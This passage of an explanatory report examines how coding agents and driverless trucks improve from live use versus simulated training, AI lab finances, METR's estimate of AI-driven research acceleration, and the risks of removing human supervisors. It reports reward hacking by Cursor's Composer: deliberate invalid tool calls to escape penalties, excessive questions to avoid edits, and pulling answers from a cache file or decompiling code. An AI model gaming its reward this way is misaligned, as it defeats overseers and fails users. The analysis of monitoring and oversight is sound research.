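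For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists longer training, better engineering data, text written by other models and a wide range of agent tasks. Grok 4.7 then used a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. A company with many users may be better able to choose and supply the right data, but these gains also took a great deal of computing.

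### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Reward hacking means gaining a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from live training in which Composer found how to avoid penalties.

In the first case, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Tool calls are the instructions an agent uses to act, such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor had been discarding every training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer had a 30% chance of completing a difficult task. A real attempt would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call would bring no penalty because the example would be discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

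In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it was not penalised for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward kept favouring them even after Composer was asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward.

The incentive resembles the one in Tab, where showing nothing earns 0 and a rejected suggestion earns −0.25. Tab is meant to hold back in this way, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But an agent that avoids a repair fails the person who asked for it, who still needs it done.

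Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Each attempt to cheat then becomes "a bug report" that helps engineers improve the training.

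The weak point is the condition about the reward, because reward hacking happens precisely when the reward does not capture what users want. The two cases also do not show that users' complaints expose the tricks. In the case of the broken commands, Cursor was discarding the whole example, so a complaint would not have helped training. In the case of the questions, engineers noticed the problem by monitoring the editing rate. Live use gave them that rate, but somebody had to choose it as a measure and realise that the fall was bad.

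Monitoring also works in simulation, where no user is involved. When Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted function during training, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor found both tricks using AI agents that monitored the training.

### Faults that users cannot see

Users could see the effects of Composer's two tricks, but a security flaw may have no visible effect. Suppose a programmer asks for a page that looks up customers by name, and the agent pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. The page works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type part of a database command instead and read every customer's record.

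This edit looks like a success by the measures in Cursor's A/B test. The programmer tries the page, finds that it works and moves on, keeping the edit and making no complaint. A safe version may do worse if it takes longer to write or is harder to read. Suppose users keep the unsafe version 90% of the time and the safe one 88% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a kept edit and −1 for a discarded one. The expected rewards are 0.80 and 0.76, so training would favour the unsafe version. The two would be equal if users found the flaw and discarded the unsafe code in another 2 of every 100 cases before Cursor computed the reward.

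They are unlikely to be that quick. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a flaw may go unnoticed for months. At one checkpoint every five hours, a flaw that somebody finds after 90 days came from a version more than 400 checkpoints old. More users would not help much either, because a million people who fail to notice the same flaw all send the same wrong signal. (Feedback from users can also reward flattery, for a similar reason.)

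Some customers review code for security, and a company could also track edits for longer and count a later security fix against the original code. But programmers rewrite old lines for many reasons, so someone would have to work out which changes fixed a flaw. Checks that don't depend on the user's opinion are more promising. In a simulated task, a hidden test can attack the customer page and penalise the agent if the attack succeeds. Engineers can run the same test on every new checkpoint before releasing it.

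For faults of this kind, simulation can therefore give a better signal than real users, but it covers only the flaws someone has thought to test for. Live feedback is strongest on things users can judge themselves, such as whether the agent understood a request, asked too many questions or changed more than they wanted. Jackson and colleagues also want to use live feedback to adapt Composer to particular organisations. Hagiu would call that within-user learning, and it too would teach the agent what those organisations accept, including any bad security habits.

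### When a task takes hours

As agents take on longer jobs, users respond less often. A programmer who reviews 20 small edits in a morning gives 20 reactions, while one who hands over a four-hour job gives only one, at the end. Jackson and colleagues expect that one reaction to be clearer, because the user is judging a finished result instead of one edit out of context. It is also less specific, because a failed job may be due to a misunderstanding in the first minute or a wrong command in the third hour.

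A long run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, so it is hard to tell from the final reward which actions helped and which hurt. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers and finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects its final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake. The training system inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records how it changes the probabilities of the model's next action. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This feedback contains much more information than a thumbs-down at the end, but a person or another program first has to find the mistake and identify a better action.

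Longer jobs also conflict with rapid updates, because an eight-hour job cannot finish within a five-hour cycle. If engineers end each batch after five hours, they train only on the shorter jobs and may make the agent worse at the longer ones. If they wait for the longer jobs, they can release at most three checkpoints a day instead of almost five. If they update the model while a job is running, some of the data will come from an older version. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was still shortening its cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

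This is easier to handle in simulated training, where no customer is waiting for the result. Composer 2's training system could replace the model's weights in the middle of a task, so later steps came from a newer version, and it had methods to limit the errors this caused. Cursor has since moved further towards simulated training. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and ways to check the answers, and large groups of agents built the environments. For Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted the reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours.

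An agent that works alone in the background also gets fewer of the small corrections that people make when they watch it. A user who sees it open the wrong file can stop it at once, and the record shows where it went wrong. If the user instead returns after four hours, they may see only a large set of changes and a message that all the tests have passed. They then have more code to check and know less about how the agent wrote it, so they can miss faults more easily at a time when each reaction counts for more in training.

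## What pays for better coding models

Composer improved far more from simulated practice than from its users' reactions. Simulated practice costs money, so revenue looks more important than usage data for improving coding models. But investors' money can buy the same computing, so the importance of revenue depends on how much of the spending customers have funded.

### Customers' money and investors' money

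Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has published detailed accounts. It applied to list its shares in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and added third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, give the main figures. In billions of dollars, they come to:

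| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 7.7 | −0.6 |

(The split of computing costs between the first two quarters follows from a ratio that Sacra gives.) Over the nine months, Anthropic earned $33.2 billion and had operating costs of $34.5 billion, so revenue covered about 96% of them. Aurora's customers covered less than 1% of its spending. Some of Anthropic's costs, including $2 billion for a donation-matching programme, used no cash, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

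Investors had paid for much more of the work a year earlier. In December 2025 Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. On those figures, customers paid for slightly less than half of what the company spent.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Sacra puts the total raised at about $125 billion, which would mean Anthropic held more cash than investors had given it. Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on November 19, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

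Anthropic needs this reserve because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion. If other costs stayed at their third-quarter rate, revenue would have to grow by nearly half to cover those costs and the payments due. Customers have paid for most of this year's computing, but the contracts for later years also depend on investors' money and future growth.

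Coding's share of the revenue is less clear. Sacra divides the revenue into usage charges (79%) and subscriptions (21%), and programmers pay both. In February, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That was about an eighth of Anthropic's average rate for the first quarter. The Claude Code figure excludes companies that pay for Claude through other coding tools, so coding's full share was larger.

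OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, more than twice its computing commitment for the year. It also has over a billion weekly ChatGPT users, so it depends less on programmers than Anthropic does.

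Cursor is much smaller. In November 2025 it said that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, and it raised $2.3 billion from investors the same month. Since August 2026 it has also been able to use money from its new owner, SpaceX. Cursor saved a great deal of money by starting from Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot had already paid for that model's initial training.

### Buying what users would otherwise supply

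A laboratory without customers can buy much of its training material, such as ready-made tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task, or "environment", includes a copy of a software project, an instruction and a program that scores the result. The laboratory can reuse these environments on every new model. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every nine days.

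Paid experts write many of these tasks and grade answers that no program can score. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. If an expert needs ten hours to write and check a task, the wages come to $850, and a million such tasks would cost $850 million. Experts can notice a security flaw that an ordinary user would miss. But they don't have to maintain the code afterwards, so they may overlook things that would annoy its owner.

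Automatically checked problems need far less human work. A compiler shows whether code runs, a test shows whether it gives the right output, and a proof checker can show whether it meets a formal specification. Most of the cost then comes from generating the attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs customers $10 per million output tokens. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 16 attempts at each of a million problems would cost $16 million at that price, plus the cost of input text and running the tests. A laboratory that runs its own model pays its own computing costs instead of the list price. However, such problems are prone to reward hacking.

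A model can also write training material, called synthetic data, including code, bugs to repair and requests from imaginary users. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, a trillion tokens would cost $20 million. Cursor collected trillions of tokens from use, but it needed a huge number of programmers to produce them. Synthetic requests are a poorer guide to what people want, because they reflect a model's predictions of what users will ask. If the model rarely writes requests that leave out a crucial detail, the next model gets little practice with such requests.

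The cheapest way to catch up is often distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 at Opus 5.5's output price. Distillation gives the weaker model good examples of complete work that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error, but it also passes on the stronger model's mistakes. The company with the best model has no stronger outside model to distil, although it can distil its own largest model into a smaller one.

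None of these can fully supply a record of the mix of jobs people bring, in their own words, and what they do with the results. That mix shifts with each release, because people hand over harder work once a model can do it. A laboratory may need only a small sample of these records to decide which tasks to buy. Usage data can therefore be valuable even if hardly any of it goes into training, because it can help the laboratory avoid spending a billion dollars on the wrong tasks.

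### When the laboratory is its own customer

A coding model can also improve its successor by helping engineers build it. Engineers at an AI company write programs that prepare data, run training and test the results, and a coding agent can do a growing share of this work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before such tools. The company says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

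Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by less than that. Under a standard economic formula, if coding makes up a share β of a researcher's work and AI multiplies the output of code by M, total output grows by a factor of

M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 2.8. If half of the extra code is padding, so that M is 4, the factor falls to 2. If coding is also only a quarter of the work, so that β = 0.25, it falls to 1.4. Faster researchers also want to run more experiments, which need computing power, so their output does not translate directly into better models.

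This route needs no data from customers, and staff can use new models before anyone outside the company. It costs money, because agents working for staff use computing power that the company could otherwise sell. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

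METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how fast this was happening in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

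The main public measurement uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

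METR's estimate depends a good deal on which models are included. Its data included models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

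METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and the causes add, AI alone would have raised it from 1 to 1.8. If the causes multiply, AI's effect would be a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

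The 80% is the least certain of these numbers. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

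Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers must still trust METR's judgment on the central question of whether AI caused the speed-up.

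There is some reason to prefer METR's account to Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

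The number matters because a doubling of progress due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

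### Does revenue buy progress or confidence?

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing and so for better models. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit this well. Its revenue depends especially closely on new models, since more than 80% of it comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*. A truck developer can earn money from the same system for years, but a coding company may lose its customers within months if its models stop improving.

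On the other view, revenue matters mainly because it leads investors to fund computing that customers could never have paid for. Anthropic's valuation grew 2.5-fold, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, while its quarterly revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters. Investors seem to have responded to sales, though two valuations are weak evidence. Suppliers may also have responded to sales, since they signed contracts worth about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

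In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but spending on computing grew by 78%, slightly faster than in the quarter before. So Anthropic did not limit its computing to what current growth would justify. But part of that spending was for serving customers, and $5 billion of it was for expensive short-term capacity, so we can't tell from the increase how much more went into new models.

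The evidence for 2026 suggests that customers are the main source of the money spent so far and that investors are guaranteeing the much larger sums to come. METR's findings complicate both views, because if training computing grew no faster than before, extra money for training runs can't explain why progress sped up. Revenue may still have contributed a lot by keeping computing growing at its usual rapid pace and paying for the agents that helped the staff.

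A fall in coding revenue would show which of the two views is right more clearly than further growth would, because sales and investment have so far risen together. Such a fall is possible, since Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that many business customers have begun to question what they spend on AI. If customers cut back and the company kept improving its models at the same rate for several years on investors' money, revenue would not have been essential. If investors withdrew as soon as sales fell, revenue's main role would have been to persuade them to invest. If investors withdrew while sales held up, the pace of progress would show how much improvement revenue alone can fund.

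Comparing companies would also help, particularly a laboratory with plenty of capital and few paying programmers against one with little capital and many paying programmers. So would knowing how Anthropic divides its computing among serving customers, training models, running experiments and powering the agents its own staff use. METR had planned to check a related division, between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

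## Removing the human supervisor

A company can usually test an improvement by comparing the new version with the old one while people use both. This doesn't work when the change is removing the human supervisor, because the supervisor has been preventing the failures the company needs to count.

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in a share e of its tasks, and a human reviewer catches a share c of those mistakes. Customers then see failures at the rate

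f = e × (1 − c).

If the system errs once in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer catches 95% of the errors, customers see one failure in 20,000 tasks. Without the reviewer, they see one in 1,000, twenty times as many. Even if the company first halves the system's error rate, failures rise tenfold.

The error rate e can't be inferred from the visible failure rate f alone. A system that errs once in 5,000 tasks, under a reviewer who catches 75% of the errors, also produces one visible failure in 20,000. If both systems ran without reviewers, this one would fail a fifth as often as the first.

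Counting the reviewer's corrections gives limited information about how often the system would fail alone, because many corrections are unnecessary. Suppose the reviewer of the first system steps in on 1% of 100,000 tasks. Of those 1,000 corrections, 95 prevent a failure, and the reviewer misses another 5 failures. The company can't tell from the log which corrections prevented failures, so it knows only that the system alone would have failed between 5 and 1,005 times.

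People also keep some work away from the system. If they do the hardest 2% of tasks themselves, and the system would fail at one in 20 of those, handing them over roughly doubles its overall error rate. Some of this work is easy to overlook because drivers do it without anyone writing it down. In Sherwood News' *PlusAI CEO David Liu, on the precipice of going public*, Liu gives examples such as finding a way round a closed road or a place to park a tractor without its trailer. He says developers discover such tasks only through real operation.

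### Estimating what would have happened

In silent running, often called shadow mode, a person drives while the software uses the sensor data to work out what it would do, without controlling the vehicle. Engineers then study the moments when its choices differed from the driver's. The method covers roads and weather in which drivers would have switched the system off.

Silent running can't show where a small disagreement would have led. At 65 miles an hour, a truck whose heading is half a degree too far left drifts about 25 centimetres sideways every second. If it has 55 centimetres to spare on each side, it leaves its lane in just over two seconds unless it corrects itself. In silent running, a person keeps the truck in the middle of the lane, so the log contains only a half-degree disagreement.

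Engineers can estimate what would have happened without a human takeover by rebuilding the scene in simulation, removing the person's action and letting the software continue. Waymo did this for a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles that its cars had driven in Arizona with trained drivers on board. The report counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 that happened only in simulation, so counting only the real ones would have missed about three fifths of the total.

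A replay's accuracy depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people do. If a cyclist swerved after the car braked, engineers have to guess what the cyclist would have done had the car kept going. A simulated cyclist who reacts too quickly can make a collision look like a near miss.

Developers can also replace the person in the vehicle with a remote worker who responds when the vehicle's software requests help. The worker may give advice while the vehicle drives itself (remote assistance) or steer and brake over a network connection (remote driving). Each request shows engineers a situation the system could not handle alone. But the software requests help only when it detects a problem, so it won't do so if it misses an obstacle.

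None of these estimates is certain, so companies usually remove the supervisor from a few routes or tasks first. A wrong estimate then affects only a small fleet, and the company can bring supervisors back before it expands.

### How truck developers decide that the driver can leave

PlusAI publishes three measures of its readiness to run trucks without drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Charts Roadmap to 2027 SuperDrive Launch* gives the early figures, and PlusAI (2026) the later ones:

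| Half-year | Safety case readiness | Autonomous miles | Trips without remote help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 97% | 69% |
| First half of 2025 | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.2% |
| Target for launch | 100% | – | Over 90% |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety case readiness measures how much of that argument and evidence PlusAI has completed. Liu describes it more simply as the share of scenarios the product covers, and told Sherwood News that the driver can leave when it reaches 100%. At the latest pace of 3.3 points per half-year, it would reach 100% in mid-2027, which fits the company's plan to launch that year.

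This percentage measures how much work is finished, not how often a truck would crash. PlusAI writes the list of scenarios, so a truck can cover all of them and still meet one that nobody thought of. The company also has a reason to finish the list on time, because it is waiting to earn money from driverless miles.

The share of autonomous miles is an even worse measure of danger. When the share is 99.8%, a person or remote operator drives an average of half a mile on a 250-mile trip. A takeover that prevents a fatal crash may last a few seconds and hardly change the figure, while a human driving a harmless detour around roadworks lowers it much more.

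The share of trips completed without remote help is mainly a guide to cost. At 85.2%, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would need staff to help with about 150 of them. The definition also seems to have changed. In 2025, a trip counted only if neither a remote operator nor the safety driver on board intervened, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, but PlusAI now mentions only remote operators. If takeovers by the safety driver no longer count against a trip, that may explain part of the rise.

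Aurora has removed people in stages, moving from safety drivers to observers requested by Paccar and then, in July 2026, to an empty driver's seat. It also expanded gradually to new routes and weather conditions. Its driverless trucks first ran between Dallas and Houston. By autumn 2025 they had covered over 100,000 miles, and Aurora had added a roughly 600-mile route to El Paso but was still testing driverless operation in rain and strong wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

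The observer stage produces better evidence than the safety-driver stage, because an observer who leaves the controls alone doesn't hide the system's mistakes. But Aurora's observers had been riding in Paccar trucks, and FreightWaves reported that the company planned to start its observer-free fleet with International trucks and a new generation of hardware. The miles driven in the Paccar trucks are weaker evidence of how the new trucks would handle, for example, a failed sensor.

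### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla is running the largest test of whether driving experience paid for by customers can lead to driverless operation. By July 2026, customers had driven 12 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to a statement by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. Musk had once suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion, according to Electrek. Customers still have to watch the road, although their total mileage has passed both figures.

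Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, compares supervised driving with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. Major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent under supervised driving, depending on the type of road. Tesla attributes part of this record to the driver's ability to take over, and argues against judging the product by its manoeuvres alone. That is a reasonable defence of a supervised product, but it also means that the collision figures reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver.

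Tesla also acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic or time of day, all of which affect when people choose to use the software. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, objects to the company's comparison with average US drivers. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he calls an earlier version of these claims "marketing puffery".

Even if Tesla's figures are correct, they don't measure how safely its software would drive without supervision. According to Electrek, the company reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The software alone would match the average driver if supervising drivers prevented about 87.5% of the major collisions that would otherwise have happened. If they prevented half, it would have one every 2.65 million miles, far better than average, but if they prevented 95%,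 it would have one every 265,000 miles, much worse than average.

Some crashes happen even with a human driver there to supervise. Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes in July 2026, a monthly record, and four were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Growing use probably explains part of the rise, since active subscriptions grew by 67% in the year to September (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

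Tesla reported 14 crashes in the first eight months of its Robotaxi service, which started with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began removing the safety monitors from the cars in January 2026. In September it put the Cybercab into service. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over in an emergency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab.

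By the end of September, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 crashes in these cars and 19 in cars with monitors. The cars without monitors had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Mileage grew faster than crashes, although Motorhead sees the monthly figures as a decline in safety. Tesla had reported only 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July, so the cars drove roughly four times that distance in August and September, with about 1.7 times as many crashes as in the previous three months.

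Many of the crashes were minor. The Cybercab had eight in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

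A remote employee was driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, according to Motorhead. A person on board used to handle such situations, but Tesla gave the job to someone who had to rely on a video link. Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

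### When programmers stop approving each step

A truck developer decides when to take the driver out, but users of coding agents have mostly made that decision themselves. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action, unless the user chose to approve actions automatically. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers examined how people's use of this choice changed with experience:

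| | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. The researchers think that experienced users now supervise by stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than checking each action in advance.

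The figures fit this explanation, but they don't measure how many mistakes users catch. A user who lets the agent run has more opportunities to interrupt it, and might stop it more often while still missing more of its errors. The comparison also includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiasts may have trusted the agent more from the start.

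Most unattended work was still short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September and early January. They grew steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design played a part. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because many new users had joined.

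Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence that people could safely intervene less, because it covers how well Claude performed as well as how often people intervened. But Anthropic's staff know the agent unusually well, and customers may be slower to spot its mistakes.

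Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. As with a truck that calls for remote help, this works only when the model detects that it is unsure.

### Why people stop noticing mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's catch rate, c, is constant, but people pay less attention when little goes wrong. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

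As automation improves, the reviewer's task becomes more like Mackworth's because mistakes become rarer. A reviewer who checks 50 tasks a day encounters a mistake about every 20 days if the system errs once in 1,000 tasks, and about every 200 days if it errs once in 10,000. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 95% to 50% as the system's error rate falls tenfold, customers still see one failure in 20,000 tasks and get no benefit from the improvement.

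*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If real reviewers did as badly, a system that errs once in 1,000 tasks would still produce a visible failure about once in 1,160 tasks even with their review, so removing the reviewers would make little difference.

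The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. But ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that they too approve out of habit. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention when a decision is about the work as a whole.

In the same experiment, which Anthropic ran on its own product, an automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. In August 2026 Anthropic made this checker the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. If a checker misclassifies a command once, it is likely to misclassify similar commands in other sessions too.

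Tesla argues that its drivers stay alert. Of 513 million lane changes, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. But that system relies partly on a camera that watches the driver, and someone can face the road without being ready for a rare mistake by the car.

A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting mistakes, as Anthropic did. If it knows f and c, it can then calculate e, the rate at which the system would fail alone. The result is accurate only if reviewers catch planted mistakes as often as real ones. If they catch 95% of the planted mistakes but only 80% of the real ones, which are subtler, a visible failure rate of one in 20,000 implies an error rate of one in 4,000, not the one in 1,000 that the company would calculate. Truck developers can run such tests in a simulator or on a closed track, where drivers know that something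 may happen, but they can't plant a real hazard on a public highway.

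## How much driving proves that a truck is safe

Once a truck runs with nobody on board, its developer can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by miles, without having to estimate how many failures a supervisor prevented. But the worst crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for months or years without one, even if its trucks were far more dangerous than human-driven trucks.

### The rule of three

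Suppose a truck has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is very nearly e^(−Fn). A truck with a high F would be unlikely to get that far. After n miles with no fatal crash, we can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any F above the value at which

e^(−Fn) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives Fn = 2.996, so the upper limit on F is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

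Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026. If none of those miles included a fatal crash, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate is 3/440,000 per mile, or about 680 per 100 million miles. That is more than 400 times the rate for large trucks with human drivers, assuming those have 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even a truck a hundred times as dangerous as a human-driven one would have about a 50% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a fatal crash.

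Bringing the limit down to 1.6 would take about 190 million miles with no fatal crash. If the human rate is really 1.3, the distance rises to 230 million miles; if it is 2, the distance falls to 150 million. The Aurora trucks hauling freight for the carrier Werner average over 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*. At that pace, the 200 trucks that Aurora wants by the end of 2026 would take about four and a half years to drive 190 million miles.

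A fleet only as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test. Over 190 million miles it would have three fatal crashes on average, and only a 5% chance of none. A single fatal crash raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need roughly 300 million miles in total to pass.

### The RAND calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made this argument about self-driving cars. They took three national rates for human drivers and worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to meet three standards of proof, all with 95% confidence:

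| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

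A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

The last row comes from the formula

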